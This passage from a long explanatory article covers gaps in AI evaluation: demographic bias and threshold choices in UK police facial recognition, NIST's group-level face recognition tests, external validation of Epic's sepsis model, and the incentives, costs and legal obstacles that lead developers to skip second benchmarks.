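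The documents show that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and they record a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". However, a possible match is any face that scores above the threshold, so these figures don't separate correct matches from incorrect ones. Some of the lost matches would have led to the right person, while others would have wasted officers' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. To judge whether the higher threshold was worthwhile, the police would have needed to know how many of each they had lost.

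The size of the fall also suggests that the test pictures were much easier than the ones police use. On the NPL's images, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of true matches found only from 99.0% to 91.9%. The volunteers in those images were in focus, with their whole faces visible. A still from a security camera may get a much lower score even when it shows the right person, so a threshold that removes few true matches in a laboratory could make police miss many genuine leads.

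The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. *Summary* gives the success rate "at the operational setting used by police" as over 99% when the right person is in the database. The NPL measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so the police probably use a lower one, in the range where the NPL found large gaps between groups.

Regulators also heard of the problem late. Home Office ministers knew about the bias by October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary business, and the department had the laboratory's final report in April 2025. It published the results that December. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week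 before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### The defence that people check every match

The Home Office's main defence is that the software does not make decisions. *Summary* describes search results as intelligence rather than evidence, and points out that a trained operator and an investigator must both examine a match before anyone acts on it. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

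Human checks surely catch many mistakes, but the NPL did not test them, so its results do not measure how much of the bias they remove. They may not remove all of it, because the software returns the most similar faces out of millions, and those are the ones people find hardest to tell apart.

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the system and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the official name for these searches. Some investigators did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a match. In a small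 number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, kinds of picture that the NPL's test left out. The database contained custody photographs that forces should have deleted, so some people who should not have been in it were at risk of a false match.

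CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match. This share is well above both the 14% under the higher threshold and the 56% before it, which suggests that police have not gone back to the stricter setting. The article also reports that forces do not always record their searches. Without those records, nobody can work out how often the matches were wrong or which groups they affected.

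### How far this was a failure of benchmarks

The Home Office added face search to the database in 2013 and upgraded the software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that the department's own tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches as before the upgrade, but more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. *Summary* mentions no test by demographic group before the upgrade went live. The department commissioned the NPL's independent test in winter 2023, about two years after the upgrade, although London's Metropolitan Police had already collected the pictures it used in 2022 to test a different company's product.

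The missing evidence before the upgrade fits the pattern of evaluation bias. If the Home Office chose the software for its overall accuracy, it would have seen a figure close to the 99.9% that the NPL measured without a threshold, which would not have prompted a closer look. But the public record does not show which benchmark results, if any, influenced the purchase, so it does not support the conclusion that a benchmark misled the department.

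From September 2024, the problem was mainly the choice of threshold. Police chiefs had test results broken down by group, which showed which groups were at risk, and a threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but they gave up that threshold to get more leads. They would have learned nothing essential from a better benchmark. The algorithm was still part of the problem, because a more accurate one would have let them reduce the bias without losing so many matches.

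The replacement, software from the company Idemia, looks much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it found every true match and returned no false ones on the same pictures, at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on its own scale. There were therefore no gaps between groups in that range. Some gaps reappeared outside it. At a much stricter setting, for example, the software found 97.4% of the true matches for Asian people and 92.5% for Black people.

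A perfect score also means that the test has become too easy to measure the software's remaining weaknesses. The test found no false matches among 60 Black women, but as many as 5% of Black women in general could still produce one under the same conditions. Matching is harder in police work, where the pictures are poorer and the database is far larger. The NPL notes that users may have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their pictures. Police could then face the same temptation to lower it, and the test does not show how large the gaps between groups would be on blurred images.

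The government now makes a stronger claim about the new software than the evidence supports. In December 2025, *Summary* described it as usable "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Eleven months later, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", leaving out the qualification about settings, which had been the central issue in the earlier dispute. The Home Office had expected the software to come into operation in 2026, but now plans to make it available to police forces from 2027.

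### The planned law

In the same announcement, the government promised a law on police use of facial recognition. An independent watchdog would oversee the technology and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police would have to follow a new code of practice and use systems that had passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the law will cover other public bodies and the watchdog will take over the work of several existing watchdogs.

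Compulsory testing would have addressed the lack of published results for each group before 2022, when the police were already using face search. It would not have prevented the decision to lower the threshold, because the police already had the test results. To prevent such a decision, the watchdog would need to know which settings forces use and have the power to challenge them. The announcement includes no specific rule about thresholds.

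William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, published the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* on 17 November 2026, when the bill had not yet reached Parliament. Webster welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

### What NIST's tests show about other algorithms

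The police case concerns one company's software, whereas NIST, the US standards institute, tests algorithms from developers around the world on the same pictures, so its results show how much the algorithms differ. Its first large study of demographic groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. The photographs came from US government records such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots.

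Most of NIST's group results come from one-to-one comparisons, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone or passport gate does. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, then counts how often the algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two different people who are of the same sex, of similar age and from the same part of the world. This is a stricter test than pairing people at random, because an algorithm can easily tell a young Polish man from an old Nigerian woman.

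In 2019, the rate of false matches in face recognition often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. It was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and higher for women than for men. But some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. The rate of failures to recognise the same person differed much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three.

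The gaps were avoidable. NIST also tested database searches like the ones British police run, and found that some algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. These algorithms were among the most accurate in the study. Wu and Bowyer's comparison of five face recognition models, described earlier, supported the same conclusion.

Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but the most accurate algorithms do not always have small gaps between demographic groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's one-to-one results as of September 2026, even as the leading algorithms changed. According to a Federation of American Scientists analysis cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false match rate among women over 65 from West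 Africa that was 358 times its rate among 35- to 50-year-old men from Eastern Europe.

That ratio compares the extremes of many small groups and does not show how common the errors are. If the system wrongly matched one pair in a million among the Eastern European men, it would wrongly match about one in 2,800 among the West African women. At a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, few people would notice. A search of millions of photographs could produce several wrong matches even at the lower rate, and thousands at the higher rate.

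An algorithm can rank first despite such a gap because NIST's main one-to-one tables rank algorithms by how often they fail to match two photos of the same person, at a threshold that keeps the overall rate of false matches low. A buyer who reads only the ranking can't tell how those false matches are distributed across groups.

NIST's groups also do not fully match the ones that matter to a British police force. NIST groups people by where they were born, so its results for West Africa do not include a Black woman born in London. Still, NIST publishes each algorithm's results by group, so a buyer can compare the gaps before choosing a product, and few other areas of AI offer anything similar.

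### A sepsis warning in new hospitals

The people missing from a developer's test can be patients at other hospitals rather than members of a particular demographic group. For example, Epic, a US company whose medical records software many hospitals use, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the model with records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

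Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model had an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The choice of threshold therefore explains much less of the poor results here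 than in the police case.

Part of the drop came from a different definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, whereas Epic had relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of new patients with the effect of a new definition. Both matter to a hospital that wants to know whether the alerts will help its staff.

Measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions are made. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again tested Epic's model in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy thus came from predictions made after the illness was already showing in patients' records,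 when a warning is least useful.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before using it. Local training directly addresses the mismatch between the developer's patients and the hospital's. But it also makes a result from one hospital weaker evidence about the version running in another, so each hospital has to test its own. A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to test its version reliably, particularly if it also wants to know whether the model works equally well for women, older patients or ethnic minorities. The Michigan studies' headline results average over all patients, so they do not show whether accuracy differs between these groups.

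## Why a second benchmark is often skipped

The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on patients from outside the three health systems that supplied its training data. Developers and researchers could run similar tests before releasing a model or publishing a paper, but judging by several counts, they usually don't.

### How often models face other data

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examines 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision. Of these, 195 tested a model. For each one, the researchers noted whether the test data came from the same source as the training data, as when a team splits one collection in two, from a different source, or from both.

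| Field | Papers that tested a model | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 97 | 78 | 28 |
| General computer vision | 73 | 72 | 21 |
| Medical imaging | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| All | 195 | 175 | 53 |

Nearly three quarters of the papers therefore never tested a model on data from another source. In medical imaging, where scanners and patients may differ from one hospital to the next, 21 of 25 papers did not. Data from another source did not necessarily represent different people. One language paper, for example, trained a model on texts about earthquakes and tested it on texts about floods. Hutchinson and colleagues report that papers rarely gave separate scores for different groups, and they found no fairness analyses.

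Their count doesn't show how many benchmarks each paper used. A team that split each of three collections into training and test parts would have three scores but would still fall under "same source". *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring this, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. In its main sample, 26,691 papers accounted for 49,008 uses of a dataset, an average of fewer than two per paper, and some of those uses may have been for training. The catalogue relies on volunteers and automatic searches, so it will have missed some uses.

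Koch and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far each research field relied on a few favourite datasets. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times a field used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use. The researchers multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Scores range from 0, when a field uses all its datasets equally, to 1, when it uses only one. By 2020 the median field scored 0.60. A field with five datasets would score 0.60 if one got 68% of the use and the other four got 8% each. After adjusting for the size and age of the fields, concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though more slowly in language research.

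For language models, the problem was instead that developers chose different tests. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced HELM, the public suite of tests mentioned earlier, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They looked up which of its 16 core tests had already been run on 30 prominent models, including in later work by other researchers. On average, a model had been tested on 17.9% of them, or about three. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model were not tested on any of the same datasets in their original papers, and several other models had no public results. Liang and colleagues then ran nearly all the tests themselves, which raised the average to 96%.

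The 17.9% figure partly reflects the choice of tests. The 16 tests were chosen for broad coverage, and several had never been run on any of the 30 models. A model evaluated on twenty other tests would have counted as untested. The figure is therefore good evidence that buyers could not compare these models, but weaker evidence that developers tested too little.

As described earlier, developers of speech recognisers took no account of accents in most of the English tests they reported. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their new benchmark with others that measure something similar, so a developer who adds a new benchmark often has no way of knowing what it contributes.

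A second benchmark may also be less independent than it looks. According to Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones, and 7.7% took all their questions from a single older benchmark. If the older one left out Nigerian English, a new benchmark built only from its questions will too. Another 27.0% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data were easy to get, and 12.3% relied on such data entirely. These percentages involve some judgement, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately well.

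The public often can't tell who a medical AI device was tested on. In 2024 Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Some manufacturers may have tested a more varied group than they described, but hospitals can't use unpublished results to choose a device.

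### A score that others can compare

Companies stay with a familiar benchmark partly because other models already have scores on it. Suppose a company reports that its recogniser gets 20% of the words wrong on a new set of Nepali-accented recordings. Readers can't tell whether that is good until rival recognisers are tested on the same recordings, whereas they can judge a LibriSpeech score immediately. The first company to use a new benchmark therefore pays for a test whose result means little to customers.

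This pull is strong enough to make researchers use tests designed for something else. Koch and colleagues found that in most computer vision fields, at least 71.9% of papers used datasets borrowed from another field. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset made for that purpose. In most fields, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been created for that field, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones, so creating another benchmark does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

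Researchers may also be asking a different question from the one that matters to users. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between testing a training method and testing a model for a particular job. Someone who invents a new training method wants to know whether it learns more from the same data than older methods do. Testing on fresh cases from the same source makes sense for that purpose, because if the cases came from elsewhere, differences between the sources would also affect the results.

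The trouble starts when a company uses the researcher's score to decide whether a model is ready for customers. It then assumes that

P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

The left side is the chance that the model's answer ŷ matches the correct answer y in use, and the right side is the same chance on the test data. The two can be close if the test resembles the use population, but nothing guarantees this when the test was built to compare training methods. The researcher has done nothing wrong and may never have claimed that the model was ready for use.

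### Rewards for a top score

Researchers build careers by getting good results on well-known benchmarks. Koch and colleagues describe such results as a form of scientific capital, which researchers use to show that their work deserves attention. Results on a new benchmark that nobody recognises bring much less of it. Hutchinson and colleagues noticed very few papers whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task, and they suspect that conference reviewers prefer new models and new tasks.

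NeurIPS tried to change this by creating a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted it would be enough, because more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses they traced involved datasets introduced by researchers at just twelve institutions. They wanted funding for people at poorer institutions to build datasets too. Rewarding people for making benchmarks also does not ensure that they think about who is in them, and few of the papers reviewed from the track's 2022 edition reported any such consideration.

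Companies have commercial reasons to care about the headline score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks, describes how companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*, Meta admitted that it had used a specially tuned version of Llama 4 for LMArena, a leaderboard based on human judgements of chatbots.

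A second benchmark offers the company much less than the first. If the model does well, the company gains a score on a test that few customers know. If it does badly for some group, the company has published evidence against its own product, while a rival that never ran the test looks better. The users who would benefit most from the result have no say in whether the company runs the test. Developers who train towards the first benchmark's tasks, as described earlier, have even less reason to run another.

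There is little direct evidence that commercial incentives stop companies from running a second benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues chose papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review shows that many scholars blame these incentives, but not how often the incentives stop a company from testing. Companies may also run tests that they do not publish. In a 2024 study cited in the review, developers had reported whether the test questions overlapped with the training data for only nine of 30 language models. Some of the other developers may have checked without publishing the result.

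### The price of another test

The simplest explanation is money, but it accounts better for not making a second benchmark than for not running one. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) reports that HELM's first edition involved more than 4,900 runs, each of one model on one test. Testing all 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial ones and took almost 20,000 hours on graphics processors for the open ones. That is a lot for a university group but little for a company that, according to the paper, may spend millions of dollars on a single model. The larger expense was probably labour, because a team of 50 people worked on HELM for a year.

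Smaller models take very little computing time to test. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from BBQ, the set designed to elicit stereotyped answers, in 53 minutes on one graphics processor. But developers repeat their tests many times while building a model, so the computing time adds up and they have good reason to reduce it.

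El Kady and colleagues tested whether such savings change a benchmark's conclusions. They ran three models on BBQ and on BBQ-V, a similar set of questions about pictures, first in full and then with several shortcuts: running more questions at the same time, storing the model's numbers less precisely (in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16), or dropping some of the questions. The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and benchmark.

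| Change | Electricity used, compared with the full test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More questions at once | 0.22 to 1.15 times | −0.35 to +0.25 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.79 to 4.26 times | −0.75 to +0.40 |
| 4-bit numbers | 0.83 to 1.14 times | −7.05 to +1.10 |
| Half the questions | 0.50 to 0.52 times | −0.32 to +1.28 |

Running more questions at once hardly affected the results and saved electricity in five of the six cases. The 8-bit version was accurate but used more electricity than the full test because it ran slowly. The 4-bit version saved little and often gave a different result. Its overall score could also obscure which kinds of questions were affected. Gemma, one of the three models, lost 7.05 points overall on BBQ, but its accuracy fell by 14.4 points on questions that contain the information needed for an answer and barely changed on those that deliberately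 lack it.

Dropping half the questions worked well on average. When El Kady and colleagues cut each benchmark to about an eighth of its size, choosing the questions in five different ways, the results depended more on which questions they kept. One model averaged 91.8% on BBQ-V, close to its 92.2% on the full test, but its results typically varied by 2.9 points between selections, compared with 0.8 points at half size. Results varied more at the smallest size in all 18 comparisons, which covered accuracy, bias and quality of reasoning for each model and benchmark.

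Shrinking a benchmark affects scores for small groups more than overall scores. The full BBQ set had about 180 questions in each of its 11 categories, such as age, religion and disability. At an eighth of that size, each category would have about 23 questions, so one answer would change its score by more than four percentage points. El Kady and colleagues recommend using the full benchmark for final claims and the same reduced set throughout development.

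The study covered only three models and two benchmarks, too few to establish that half a benchmark is a safe size in general. But its results suggest that a developer who can afford only one full benchmark could instead run half of it and half of another drawn from different people, for roughly the same money. Each group's score would be less precise, but the developer would learn something about people the first benchmark leaves out.

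Developers can run a second benchmark only if one exists, and building one can be expensive, as FHIBE showed. Koch and colleagues add that some datasets need material that only a few institutions hold, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Cost is therefore a much better explanation for the shortage of varied benchmarks than for developers' failure to run the existing ones.

### Missing labels and privacy law

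Many datasets do not record which groups people belong to. A model can still score lower overall on a second benchmark without group labels, but nobody will be able to tell which groups it works poorly for.

Even when labels exist, the usual way of scoring a model ignores them. Hutchinson and colleagues express this habit as an assumption about how useful a model is:

Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y)

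Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and X is the input, together with anything known about the person it describes. X does not appear on the right-hand side, which means the evaluator compares the model's answer with the correct one and ignores the input. For a speech recogniser, this means counting wrong words without checking who spoke them. Developers could correct this for a benchmark like Common Voice, whose speakers describe their own accents, without collecting new data.

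Privacy law is a more serious obstacle in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations from processing data about people's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A bank that never asked its customers about their ethnicity can't easily start asking in order to test a model. But age and sex aren't on the list of specially protected data, so the law may explain why a company has no results by ethnicity, but it is a poor excuse for having none for women or older people.

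The EU's AI Act tries to remove part of this obstacle. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, lending and medical care. It requires their training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting. A developer that tested only on Americans would struggle to meet this standard for a system it sells to Greek hospitals.

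The same article allows developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from being passed to others, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. A company that lacks this data still has to ask people for it or find another lawful source, and some people will refuse.

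These rules also do little to solve the problem of small groups. A representative test set may include very few people from a minority, and Article 10 doesn't say how many cases from each group are enough. Benchmarks will help to fill such gaps. Eriksson and colleagues note that the Act gives benchmarks a role in judging whether high-risk systems are accurate enough and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. If those benchmarks are narrow, a system could satisfy the regulator even if it works poorly for some of its users.

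The timetable has weakened the pressure on developers too. Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025, and makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for serious risks. But Article 10 does not cover general-purpose models as such. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including the data rules, were scheduled to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also proposed letting developers of AI systems that are not high-risk process protected data to correct bias.

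### Small groups and the choice of groups

Some developers have a second benchmark with labels, but it has too few cases from each group to give a precise score. A careful evaluator may then prefer to publish no score, as Meta did with its recordings of non-binary speakers.

That caution would be easier to accept if researchers applied it to their other results. Of the 195 papers Hutchinson and colleagues read, only 26 reported any margin of error and 31 tested for statistical significance. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Researchers who publish an overall score without a margin of error can hardly object that a group's score would be uncertain. They could publish both scores with margins of error, so readers would see that the group's score is less certain because its sample is smaller.

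Choosing the groups is also difficult because any list leaves somebody out. A company selling a speech recogniser in Britain could test Scottish, Nigerian and Polish accents, and could also separate older Scottish women from younger ones, but every further division needs more test cases. BBQ has categories that combine race with gender and race with social class, but a model might still fail people who differ in a way that no category covers.

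For a study of disaggregated evaluation published in 2022, Madaio and colleagues spoke to 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing metrics, identifying the groups that mattered most and finding data about them. Business priorities also led them to focus on customers rather than marginalised groups. The sample is small and comes from companies willing to discuss fairness, so other companies may well do less.

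Developers who want to measure bias directly must also choose a test, and common bias tests can rank the same models in different orders. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of four such tests whose makers had not defined terms like "stereotype". If a company can't tell which test is right, it may decide to run none. But the doubt is mostly about what counts as bias. A company that sells speech recognition already knows what a wrong word is, so it can count wrong words for each accent without settling that question.

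When numbers are hard to get, Hutchinson and colleagues suggest starting with comments from people the model affects, because even a few can reveal problems that a score does not show. A call centre could learn from a dozen complaints that its speech recogniser works poorly for Nepali customers, then decide whether to pay for a proper test. However, complaints cannot give an error rate, and people who have already given up on a product may not complain.

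### The case for standard benchmarks

Defenders of standard benchmarks have good reason to worry about what would replace them. Liang and colleagues found that developers tested models differently even on the same benchmark. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, some had trained the model further before the test, while others had only given it written prompts. Small differences in the prompts could move one model's accuracy on the same test from 30% to 80%. When a buyer compares scores from two companies' reports, the difference might come more from the prompts than from the models.

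Liao and colleagues report that BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, can change by as much as 1.8 points depending on settings such as whether capital letters count, while the two best systems in one ranking were only 0.14 points apart. They also report that, over several years, most of the new methods claimed as advances in recommending products or films did not beat older ones. Researchers had often compared a carefully adjusted new method with a badly adjusted old one. A shared test under fixed conditions makes such mistakes easier to spot.

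Using many tests would also make it easier for companies to report only the results that favor them. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and chance alone decides which model leads on each of ten tests. On average, each model will lead on five, and the chance that a given model leads on none is less than one in a thousand. Both companies could then truthfully advertise several wins. If everyone agrees on one test beforehand, neither company can choose the result it prefers.

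A shared benchmark is also open to people without much money. Koch and colleagues point out that rich institutions can pay to collect and label the data once, and everyone else can then use it. Researchers can also see quickly whether an idea works, without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review. Koch and colleagues accept that a field needs to concentrate on a benchmark to some degree, if only to find out whether it is any good.

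Defenders of relying on one benchmark can also cite past results. Liao and colleagues report that years of reusing the same test sets produced little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks and in more than 100 competitions on the data science website Kaggle. In HELM's first edition, models with higher average accuracy also tended to do better when the researchers changed the dialect of the text. A company could reasonably hope that the model with the best standard score would be the right one.

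Critics can accept nearly all of this and still want a second benchmark. The arguments about prompts, settings and badly adjusted rivals are reasons to test all models under the same conditions, which can be done with more than one set of people. HELM ran 30 models on 16 core tests with the same style of prompt, so its results were broader and easier to compare than those developers had published. NIST likewise gives every face recognition company the same test and publishes the results by group.

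Companies can report results selectively partly because they choose their own tests. They could not pick their best five results if an outside body fixed a list of ten tests and published all the scores. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues worry that separate private leaderboards will confuse buyers by ranking the same model high in one place and low in another. They would keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it works.

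Truong and colleagues point to the SAT, the American college admission test, as an example to follow. Its publisher keeps current questions confidential but releases studies of how well the scores predict university grades for different demographic groups. A similar study for an AI benchmark would compare its scores with how well models later served each group of users. They also warn that an organisation that both runs a private test and sells services to the companies it ranks has a conflict of interest, so outsiders need to be able to check its methods.

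The evidence on overfitting does not rebut the critics either, because it comes from new cases much like the old ones, not from people the benchmark leaves out. Liao and colleagues present that evidence as good news, but they also observe that researchers had only recently begun to study in depth whether progress on one dataset carries over to another. In HELM, the more accurate models were usually more robust to changes of dialect, but some models lost a great deal of accuracy on some tests, and only a further test could have identified them.

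Defenders of using a single benchmark are right that somebody has to choose, pay for and update a wider set of tests. Even a wider set will leave some people out. HELM's first edition covered several varieties of English but no other language. It was published with a list of what was missing, including other languages, so a company planning to use one of the models in Swahili at least knew that it would have to run its own test.
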